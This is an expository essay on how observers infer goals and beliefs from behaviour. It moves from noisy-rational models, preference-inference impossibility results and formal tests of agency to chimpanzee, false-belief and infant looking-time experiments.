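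Stich's proposal has drawbacks. He takes beliefs to be inner states that help to cause behaviour, so he accepts that brain science could show that beliefs don't exist. Assuming that others are like us also gives poor predictions when they are better than we are at something. A weak chess player who expects a grandmaster to play as he does will expect an even game, but if he expects good moves he will expect to lose. People probably use both methods, assuming likeness to predict familiar mistakes and assuming good play to predict opponents such as Deep Blue.

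### Rational choice with noise

Economists and computer scientists often use a formula that allows for mistakes while keeping a standard of good choice. They call an agent noisily rational if it picks action *a* with probability proportional to exp(bQ(a)). Here Q(a) is how much the action is worth to the agent, and b is how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the probability of picking the better one is:

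P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b))

If two actions differ by 1, an agent picks the better one 50% of the time at b = 0, 73% at b = 1 and 95% at b = 3. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones. At b = 1, the agent picks the worse action 27% of the time if the two differ by 1, but only 5% if they differ by 3.

An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer goals. Suppose a man is equally likely to be heading for the kitchen or the garden. At each of three corners, turning left is better by 1 if he wants the kitchen and worse by 1 if he wants the garden. If b = 1, each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the kitchen by 2.7. After three left turns the odds are about 20 to 1, so the observer can be 95% sure that he wants the kitchen.

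Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people reason like this in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Participants watched a figure move through a simple maze with three possible goals, and rated along the way how likely it was to be heading for each. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of a model that assumed the figure was noisily rational. The correlations were above 0.9 when the model allowed the figure's goal to change during the movement. The fit was worse when the goal was fixed, since some of the figures changed direction. The experiment is good evidence that people expect approximate rationality, at least in simple mazes. It can't show that they are right to expect it, because the figures were animations and had no goals.

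The formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose not eating chocolate is worth 1 more to Smith than eating it, and b = 1. The formula then gives a chance of about two in a million that he eats it ten times out of ten. An observer who saw him do this and relied on the formula would conclude that Smith, on reflection, preferred to eat the chocolate and get hives. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make the general point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated mistakes of the same kind mislead anyone who assumes noisy rationality.

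### An agent with its goals reversed

An observer cannot infer both people's goals and their mistakes from behaviour alone, because changing the signs of both b and Q leaves the formula unchanged, since (−b) × (−Q) = bQ. An agent with b = 1 that wants the kitchen behaves exactly like an agent with b = −1 that wants to avoid it and reliably chooses badly. An observer who assumed that b was −1 would be 95% sure, after the same three left turns, that the man wanted the garden. The reversal still works if Q also includes the value of later actions, provided that Q is calculated from what the agent will really do.

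The two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the man for longer doesn't help, as it might with Brown and Jones. In this respect the accounts are like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but the choice between them matters to a friend who wants to help the man and needs to know whether to open the kitchen door or lock it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer has to divide this behaviour into a reward function, which states how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function whatever will fit the behaviour, given a suitable planner. Three of the possible accounts are especially cheap to construct:

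- The person values nothing and simply behaves in this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person values not doing what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

Preferring the simplest account, the one with the shortest description, does not rule these out. Suppose a sensible account of someone's goals and biases takes 10,000 bits. Applying the planner to the goals produces the behaviour, so the behaviour takes little more than 10,000 bits to describe. Adding "and they value doing exactly that" might take another 100. The second account in the list is therefore at most slightly longer than the sensible one, and the same is true of the other two. Reversing the sensible account, so that every goal becomes its opposite and the planner pursues it backwards, also takes only a few extra bits.

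Like Dennett's criterion, this argument needs a reasonably neutral language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is much longer than the three simple ones, because it has to state the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked. The sensible account therefore contains information that is not in the behaviour.

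Computer models are improving at predicting human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. Even a perfect version of Centaur would leave its users in the same starting position as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, able to predict everything Smith will do but unable to tell whether eating the chocolate is a mistake.

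The result causes trouble for Dennett's criterion of a real pattern. A sensible account of Smith and its exact reverse compress his behaviour almost equally well, so we can't use the criterion to decide which gives his real desires. Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs and desires settle the matter. They start by assuming that Smith is rational, which excludes the reversed account, and that he desires things such as survival and comfort, which excludes the account on which he just wants to do whatever he does. This defends the rationality assumption better than the argument from evolution does. It only requires us to count people as trying to get what they want, not as trying to avoid it, so they need not be very rational.

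### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for whatever an observer has to add to the behaviour. Assuming noisy rationality with a known, positive b is enough in simple choices. If a woman picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and b = 1, tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee. But Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even a small mistake about how an agent chooses can lead to large mistakes about its goals.

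Another approach is to assume a list of biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer which ones the person has. This could explain why Smith eats the chocolate but avoids the shops that sell it. The observer still has to decide in advance which biases to include.

An observer can also start with tasks in which the person's goal is known. If a man is trying to win a game, his moves show how he makes mistakes, and the observer can use this to work out what he wants elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents in 2019. They also tried starting with a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit the agents' behavior. The first method assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in both settings, and the second assumes that they are nearly rational.

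Looking inside the agent may help too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one other hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or when they were low. But the check works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and deciding whether it does is part of the same problem of interpretation.

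People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Stich's proposal suggests that one of these may be that others choose roughly as we do. If we assume this of Smith, we can recognise a craving that he will regret, because we have had cravings of our own. The assumption is reasonable for a neighbour, but much less so for a frog or a chess program.

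## Can behaviour alone tell an agent from a mechanism?

Someone who tries to work out what a frog wants assumes that it wants something. Formulas for inferring goals are built on the same assumption, so they would return a goal even for a falling stone. An observer could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it falls along a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict that curve directly.

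*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the contrast between agent and mechanism into a calculation. The observer predicts a system's behaviour both as a mechanism that follows rules and as an agent that pursues a goal, then checks which predictions were better.

### Rules against goals

In the calculation, a system receives an input and produces an output at each step. A "device" is a rule that gives the probability of each output, given everything that has happened so far. The observer doesn't know which rule to try, so they assign a weight to each rule in a list. Under the device hypothesis, the observed behaviour has probability D, the weighted average of the probabilities that the rules give it.

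An "agent" is a goal together with an error rate, ε. For each goal on a second list, the observer works out the best actions at every step. The agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, and then over the goals, to get a probability A. If both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives:

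P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Suppose a system makes 20 moves, each with four options, and always takes the single best option for a certain goal. The average of (1 − ε)²⁰ over all error rates ε is 1/21. With four goals on the list, A is at least 1/84, whereas someone who guessed all 20 moves at random would get them all right about once in a trillion attempts.

The device hypothesis also predicts better with repetition. It assigns each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 the first time the system is in a given situation. If the system turns left, the probability of left rises to 2/5 the next time, and it keeps rising, to 3/6 and then 4/7, as long as the system keeps turning left there.

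### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. It can face six things (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons) after any of four moves, which makes 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ ways to assign a move to every situation. Described as an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons.

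They report negative log likelihoods, −ln D and −ln A, so a lower number means a better prediction. A difference of d between the two means odds of eᵈ to 1.

| Movement | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
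| Random | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route. The balloon it led to was hard to reach, and the longer route gave the observer more moves to judge by.

The random run exposes a weakness of the method. A pure-chance hypothesis, which gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at all 100 steps, would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63. That is better than either of the observer's hypotheses, and it would be favoured over the device hypothesis by about 20 to 1. The device hypothesis won only because the observer had to choose between two poor descriptions.

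In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device hypothesis scored 64.49 and an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.14, which favoured the device by about a trillion to 1. But an agent that could change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, scored 30.30, which favoured the agent by about 700 trillion to 1. The triangle's movements were the same in both comparisons. Even enormous odds therefore show only which of the tested hypotheses did best, and there may be a better one that wasn't tested.

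The same problem affects a run in which the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The calculation classified the triangle as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think it seems less like an agent once one knows the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the calculation never tested that description.

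### Can the observer avoid choosing a list?

An observer could treat every rule that a computer can follow as a possible device, and weight each rule by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits needed to state it. But some of these rules contain a planning program that works out the best action for a goal. If that program takes 500 bits, the observer can redescribe any agent as a device with about 500 extra bits, so the evidence for a goal could never exceed about 500 bits, however long they watch.

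Goals gain a bigger advantage only if the observer counts computing time as well as bits. This fits the chess player in the Game of Life, where the intentional stance mainly saved work. But Orseau and colleagues point out that the time spent on planning isn't counted against the agent hypothesis, so everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting each bit of a goal's description twice. The system's behaviour doesn't determine how large this correction should be.

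For some systems, it matters little whether we describe them as agents or mechanisms. One network in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead, so it only reacts to the board, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's numerical weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat the room when it is too cold", is about as short as the goal-based one, "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

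### A goal for everything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, challenge the idea that behaviour can separate agents from other systems. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The observer imagines an environment and a definition of success, then asks whether any other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. If none would, the observer can consistently treat the system as believing it is in that environment and wanting to succeed. The imagined environment can be completely different from the real one.

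Every system passes this test. In an environment where success is impossible, no behaviour has a better chance than any other, so a stone on a beach is doing as well as anything could. Interpreting the stone this way is useless for predicting what it will do, because any other behaviour would fit the interpretation equally well.

A stricter test is whether a behaviour is better than all others for some goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every deterministic behaviour, meaning one that never varies in the same circumstances, passes this test, and that no other behaviour does.

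For any such behaviour, one can imagine an environment that sends random inputs and offers a 3/4 chance of success at each step. If the system departs from the behaviour, it gets no further chances. A system that never departs from it is certain to succeed eventually. One that first departs at the third step gets only three chances, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64, which makes it worse at achieving this goal. A clock has a goal of this kind, and so does Block's machine that looks up every answer.

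Random behaviour can't do better than every non-random alternative, because its chance of success is an average of theirs. If always turning left succeeds 60% of the time and always turning right succeeds 40% of the time, choosing by a fair coin toss succeeds 50% of the time. If left and right are equally good, the coin toss does just as well as either.

McGregor and colleagues present the result as an obstacle for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. It is a serious obstacle for anyone who hoped to identify agents as the systems whose behaviour is best for some goal. But the imagined environment can't be described without first describing the system's whole behaviour, as with the person in the previous section who values doing exactly what they do, so Orseau and colleagues can give such a goal a tiny weight. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own theory has no way to rank interpretations.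 They also doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does.

They suspect that the missing ranking is related to limits on a system's memory and thinking. In one of their examples, a driver with no memory has to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. If he always turns, he leaves at the first, and if he never turns, he drives on for ever. If he turns with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability (1 − p)p, which peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. So for drivers without memory, the one best behaviour for this goal is random.

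Their theory also shows how a goal can make an agent seem to hold strange beliefs. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an agent has already succeeded, but it can't tell whether it has. Lever A would bring a second success if there has been a first, and lever B would bring a first success if there has not. Only the first success counts, so the agent should pull B. An observer who didn't know that only the first success counts would think the agent was sure it had failed.

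### Reading beliefs from inner states

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer knows a machine's inner states and how inputs change them. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) The observer assigns each state a belief, in the form of probabilities for facts the machine can't see. When an input arrives, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The machine's output must also be the best action for its assigned goal, given that belief. Biehl and Virgo ask only whether the interpretation is consistent, whereas Dennett asks whether it improves prediction.

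Their example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. We can read the number as the probability that a hidden switch is on. In state 0.5, the machine produces an output that, on this interpretation, leaves the switch on with probability 0.45. It then receives an input that has a 90% chance of occurring if the switch is on and a 40% chance if it is off. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of:

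(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's own rule, which doesn't refer to a switch, also takes it from 0.5 to 0.648. The interpretation would be just as consistent without a switch, so the machine's beliefs can be reasonable but false.

This check is stricter than asking whether behaviour fits a goal, but Block's machine still passes. The machine's place in its tree records the whole conversation, so an observer can assign to each place whatever a perfect reasoner would believe after that conversation. If the machine's goal is to give the stored replies, its actions are also the best ones. Aunt Bertha would probably fail, since Biehl and Virgo require exact updating by Bayes' rule.

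### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug can. A method that considers only what a system does might therefore count the rock as an agent that wants to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism of Orseau and colleagues, and adds that a system with a single yes-or-no choice has behaviour too short to compress. It proposes instead that agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions had different effects. By this definition the rock is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

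In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slides the other way 25% of the time. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

Now suppose an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start to choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes it slide the opposite way from the one it chose 75% of the time.

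This kind of experiment can also separate ends from means. If the experimenter ensures that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts to changes in what the system's actions do, but the finished system usually doesn't. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process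 that made them.

A chess program is harder to classify. If the rules changed so that bishops moved like knights, it would keep playing ordinary chess. If an engineer entered the new rules, it would look for good moves under them. Whether the program is an agent then depends on whether entering the rules counts as informing it or rebuilding it. Kenton and colleagues require that a system be aware of a change. This is easy to arrange for a person, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for many machines.

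### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The causal test gives a yes or no answer, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score. It compares predictions that assume a certain goal with predictions made by guessing. For a goal that a utility function U represents, the score is:

MEG(U) = max over b of the average of Σ [ln P_b(action) − ln(1/n)]

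MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The sum covers all the system's decisions, and n is the number of actions available at each. P_b(action) is the probability that a noisily rational agent with utility function U and reliability b would do what the system did. Noisily rational behaviour is the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal and how well the system pursues it.

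Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best-fitting value of b is ln 2, which gives the right action a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. Knowing the goal therefore reduces the information needed to specify each choice by 0.28 bits for the first mouse and 1 bit for the second.

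This is close to Dennett's criterion for real patterns, but leaves out the bits needed to state the goal. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because b can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

They tried the measure in a small grid world with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. When they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for a given goal also fell when they enlarged the area that counted as that goal, even though the agent still behaved perfectly, because success by accident had become easier. The score stayed high when they searched for the goal that fitted best, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area and so looked as if it wanted only that part.

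The result depends heavily on which goals are allowed. Any deterministic system gets the highest possible score if it can be assigned the goal of doing what it does, which is essentially the trivial goal from the theorems of McGregor and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as the system's position. The measure is also worse than the causal test at separating means from ends. If the system's actions can affect the end only through the means, the system scores at least as high for the means as for the end.

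In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese where there is none, so its search can't be told apart from random wandering. In another, a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure should give zero in both cases, because the mouse's choices make no difference to the result. That seems right for a measure of evidence, which is how they tell readers to understand it. A score of zero means that the experimenter should test the mouse again where its choices do affect the result, for example with cheese present.

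Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is harder to answer. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, to win by a certain margin or to win quickly. More matches could rule out some of these goals, but one can always describe others that fit all the matches so far equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Still, how well a stated model fits is a matter of fact.

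### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making choices that the system doesn't settle. They start from four conditions for agency. An agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to pursue that goal. Each condition requires a choice:

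- **Boundary:** A man's stick can count as part of him or as part of his surroundings.
- **Source:** Whether an action starts inside the system depends on which variables the observer's causal model includes.
- **Goal:** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have exactly that as its goal, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adjustment:** A fixed rule produces different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes, so an observer can call the system adaptive or not.

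Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. They offer a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Someone who includes the designers in the system will call the thermostat an agent, and someone who leaves them out will not. But both can agree that the thermostat would switch on a cooler in a cold room, and that its designers would have prevented this if they had known. They disagree about what to call an agent. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose a frame by how well it helps to predict or explain, as Dennett would.

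Some recent work looks for a definition of agency that depends less on the observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that interpretations can vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. The first levels are pursuing a goal, switching between goals and generating new ones. For example, an observer who considered only fixed goals interpreted the triangle that changed balloons as a device. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency only from behaviour is circular, and proposes a necessary condition based on how a system processes information. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that a system can keep itself going and recover from disturbances without anticipating anything, and so without being an agent in the strong sense.

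These proposals may pick out an important class of systems, but they change the question from "Which description predicts best?" to "What produces the behaviour?" No definition has settled the matter. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for AI agents, but treats defining "goal" and "belief" precisely as an open task.

Inner workings also matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Suppose the cheese has been in the top right corner of every maze so far, and a mouse has always gone there. It may want the cheese, or it may just go to that corner. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure can't tell these goals apart when the cheese is always in that corner. Moving the cheese would show which goal the mouse has, but if nobody can move it, the only other evidence is inside the mouse.

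## How infants and animals read action, and where false-belief tests came from

Many of the actions infants see are as ambiguous as those of the mouse whose cheese never moves. Someone who keeps reaching for the toy on the left may want that toy or may just reach left every time. Amanda Woodward tested how infants interpret such reaches in a 1998 experiment, which Csibra (2003) describes in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*. She showed them the same reach until they lost interest, then swapped the toys. Infants as young as six months looked longer when the hand went to the old place for the new toy than when it went to the new place for the old toy. They seem to have expected the person to keep reaching for the same toy.

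That expectation doesn't require the infant to think about what the person believes, so it falls short of the intentional stance. Psychologists have spent almost fifty years looking for experiments that could show whether a subject attributes beliefs to others, starting with a study of a chimpanzee.

### Sarah and the videotapes

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to themselves and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and people use them to make predictions. Their subject was Sarah, a 14-year-old chimpanzee who had taken part in other experiments for ten years and watched a lot of television.

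Sarah, a chimpanzee, watched short videos of a man in a cage who was trying to get bananas. The bananas either hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars, sometimes with a box in the way. In one video, the box was loaded with cement blocks. A trainer paused the video, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so that he couldn't give her hints. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose the solution 21 times out of 24. Someone guessing would do that well about once in 7,000 attempts. All three mistakes were on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff suggest that chimpanzees are so strong that Sarah didn't see why anyone would unload a box before moving it.

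She also did well on problems that didn't involve food. When the man struggled to get out of a locked cage, she chose a photograph of a key. When he shivered beside a heater that had gone out, she chose a photograph of a burning roll of paper, which could relight it. She could also tell the burning roll from an unlit one and a burnt-out one.

Sarah might have been choosing what she would do herself, without thinking about the man's mind. To test this, Premack and Woodruff made videos of her favourite trainer, Keith, and of a man she didn't seem to like, whom they call Bill. Most of the wrong photographs now showed an accident, such as the man falling over the box. Sarah chose the solution for Keith all eight times, but for Bill only twice out of eight. If she had been choosing what she would do herself, it shouldn't have mattered who the man was. But her choices for Bill look more like wishes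 than predictions, and the same could be true of her earlier choices.

### Why the other person has to be mistaken

Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed to the man a desire for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them. Three philosophers who commented on the paper, Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, saw that she didn't need to attribute the knowledge. Everything the man believed about the cage was true, and Sarah could see the cage, so she could predict what he would do from what he wanted and how things were. A false belief makes a better test because the person's belief and the facts then lead to different predictions.

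Harman suggested an experiment in which one chimpanzee watches another see a banana go into one of two pots. While the second chimpanzee is distracted, someone moves the banana to the other pot. If the first chimpanzee expects the second to reach into the original pot, it seems to understand that the second has a false belief.

Dennett thought that young children had already passed such a test at Punch and Judy shows. Punch gets ready to throw a box over a cliff, thinking Judy is inside, and the children, who saw her climb out behind his back, squeal with delight. Dennett took their excitement as very good evidence that they understand Punch's mistake. But a child might also squeal because a box is about to go over a cliff, or because the other children are squealing, so it is safer to ask the child for a prediction.

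### Maxi, Sally and Anne

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner did this in 1983 with children between three and nine. In the story, which PsyBlog retells, a boy called Maxi sees his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard and then goes out to play. While he is away, she uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The researchers asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came back. They told each child two such stories. None of the three-year-olds was right about both, compared with 57% of children between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine.

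Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used a simpler story with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble, where it really is, and where it was at the start. The last two questions are needed because a child who had lost track of the marble could answer the first one wrongly without being wrong about beliefs. Each child saw two versions of the story.

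| Children | Number | Average age | Average verbal mental age | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| With Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Neither | 27 | 4 years 5 months | not measured | 23 (85%) |

Every child answered both control questions correctly. All 16 autistic children who failed the belief question pointed to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children have a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs. General learning difficulties can't explain the result, since the children with Down's syndrome had lower mental ages and nearly all passed.

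Children might still fail the false-belief test for some reason unrelated to understanding minds. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph before Anne moves the object, and the child has to say where the object will be in the picture. The picture is out of date, as Sally's belief is, but the child doesn't have to think about what Sally thinks. Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss found in 1992 that most autistic children answered correctly about photographs but failed when asked about beliefs.

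Younger children without autism make the same mistake as the 16 autistic children. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts (2016) report that children under four do worse than chance whether the question is where Sally will look or where she thinks the marble is. They nearly always choose the marble's real location rather than guessing.

But failing doesn't prove that a child lacks the concept of false belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child also has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should.

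Passing the test may not prove much either. In experiments reported by Medical Xpress (2021), researchers added a third box, always empty, to Maxi's story. Young children then split their choices evenly between the box where Maxi had left his chocolate and the third box. They may have reasoned that Maxi didn't see the chocolate being moved, so he doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. With only two boxes, this reasoning happens to give the right answer.

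The Sally-Anne results suggest that not all four-year-olds reason this way. In the second version the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, so the children could choose between two empty places. If the 23 children who passed had chosen between them at random, the chance of all 23 being right would have been about one in eight million.

### A ball that jumps over a barrier

Infants can't answer questions, but researchers can time how long they look at something. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds an animation of a small ball and a large one with a barrier between them. As Wik (2021) describes it in *Teleological Stance*, the balls take turns swelling and shrinking, as if greeting each other. The small ball moves up to the barrier, stops and goes back. Then it jumps over the barrier and touches the large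 ball.

The infants watched this until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier. In one test animation the small ball jumped as before, with nothing in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large ball. The infants looked longer at the jump, as if the ball had done something odd, even though the straight path was new to them and infants normally look longer at what is new.

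A control group saw the same test animations, but in the animation they watched beforehand, the barrier stood behind the small ball, so the ball never needed to jump. These infants looked about equally long at both test animations. The jump was therefore not more interesting in itself, and the first group's reaction must have depended on having seen the ball jump for a reason.

Wik combined the results of 15 papers on this effect, covering 1,020 infants between 3 and 15 months old. On average, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by 0.43 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen infant watching the inefficient action would look longer than a randomly chosen infant watching the efficient one about 62% of the time. In the control conditions, the average difference was close to zero. Wik also found signs that researchers had published successful experiments more often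 than unsuccessful ones, so the true effect may be smaller.

Looking times are hard to interpret, since an infant might look longer at an event only because it looks different from the last one. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) examined this in 76 studies of how infants reason about objects and people. Unexpected events and visually new ones increased looking by similar amounts, but the two effects varied independently. For example, only the response to unexpected events changed with age. This makes it less likely that the infants' surprise at the jump was only a response to how it looked.

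The swelling and shrinking might have made the balls seem alive. In a later version, Csibra, Gergely and others left it out, and the ball flew over the barrier with no sign of whether it moved by itself or had been thrown. Infants aged 9 and 12 months again looked longer at the unnecessary curve once the barrier was gone, but 6-month-olds did not. For the control group, the barrier had a gap underneath that the ball could have passed through, and the difference in looking time disappeared.

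### Why the chicken crossed the road

The title of the 1995 paper credited one-year-olds with taking the intentional stance, but Gergely and Csibra soon decided that this claim was too strong. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. One is "to get to the other side", and the other is that it wanted to be on the other side. The first mentions only a place and the fact that crossing leads there, while the second makes that place the content of a desire in the chicken's mind.

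They argue that infants need only the first kind of explanation, which they call the teleological stance. It connects an action, a goal and the physical constraints on reaching it. The action makes sense if it is the most efficient way to reach the goal under those constraints. The small ball jumps because the barrier is in the way, and when the barrier is gone, the most efficient path is a straight line. The infant doesn't have to suppose that the ball thinks the barrier is there.

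This also lets an infant work out whichever of the three is missing. Csibra describes an animation in which a large ball chases a small one off the screen, so the end of the chase is not visible. When the experimenters later showed the rest of the scene, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball went past the small one than if it stopped beside it. In another animation, a screen hid whatever the ball was jumping over. When the experimenters removed the screen, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it. Nine-month-olds did not respond this way to either animation, according to Wik.

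We move from the teleological stance to the intentional stance by attributing the goal to the agent as a desire and the constraints as beliefs. Csibra and Gergely note that both stances give the same predictions when the beliefs are true. We predict that Dennett's mouse will go to the hole with the cheese whether we reason from where the cat is or from where the mouse thinks the cat is. Since most everyday beliefs are true, someone who reasoned only from goals and facts would rarely make a wrong prediction.

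Such a person would wrongly predict that Maxi will go to the green cupboard, since the chocolate is there, he wants it and nothing stops him from opening the door. Children under four usually answer such questions the same way. Csibra and Gergely think that children come to attribute beliefs partly to deal with such cases. If children imagine that the chocolate is still in the blue cupboard, and take this to be what Maxi believes, his behaviour makes sense again.

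### How little do infants need to assume?

Some psychologists think even the teleological stance credits infants with too much. Skerry and Spelke (2014) mention the proposal that infants can predict the path of an action without representing it as having a goal. Liu and Spelke (2017) considered whether infants expect only certain visible features, such as movement along a flat surface by something that faces its goal. They showed six-month-olds unfamiliar curved paths and found that looking times depended on whether the obstacles made the curve necessary.

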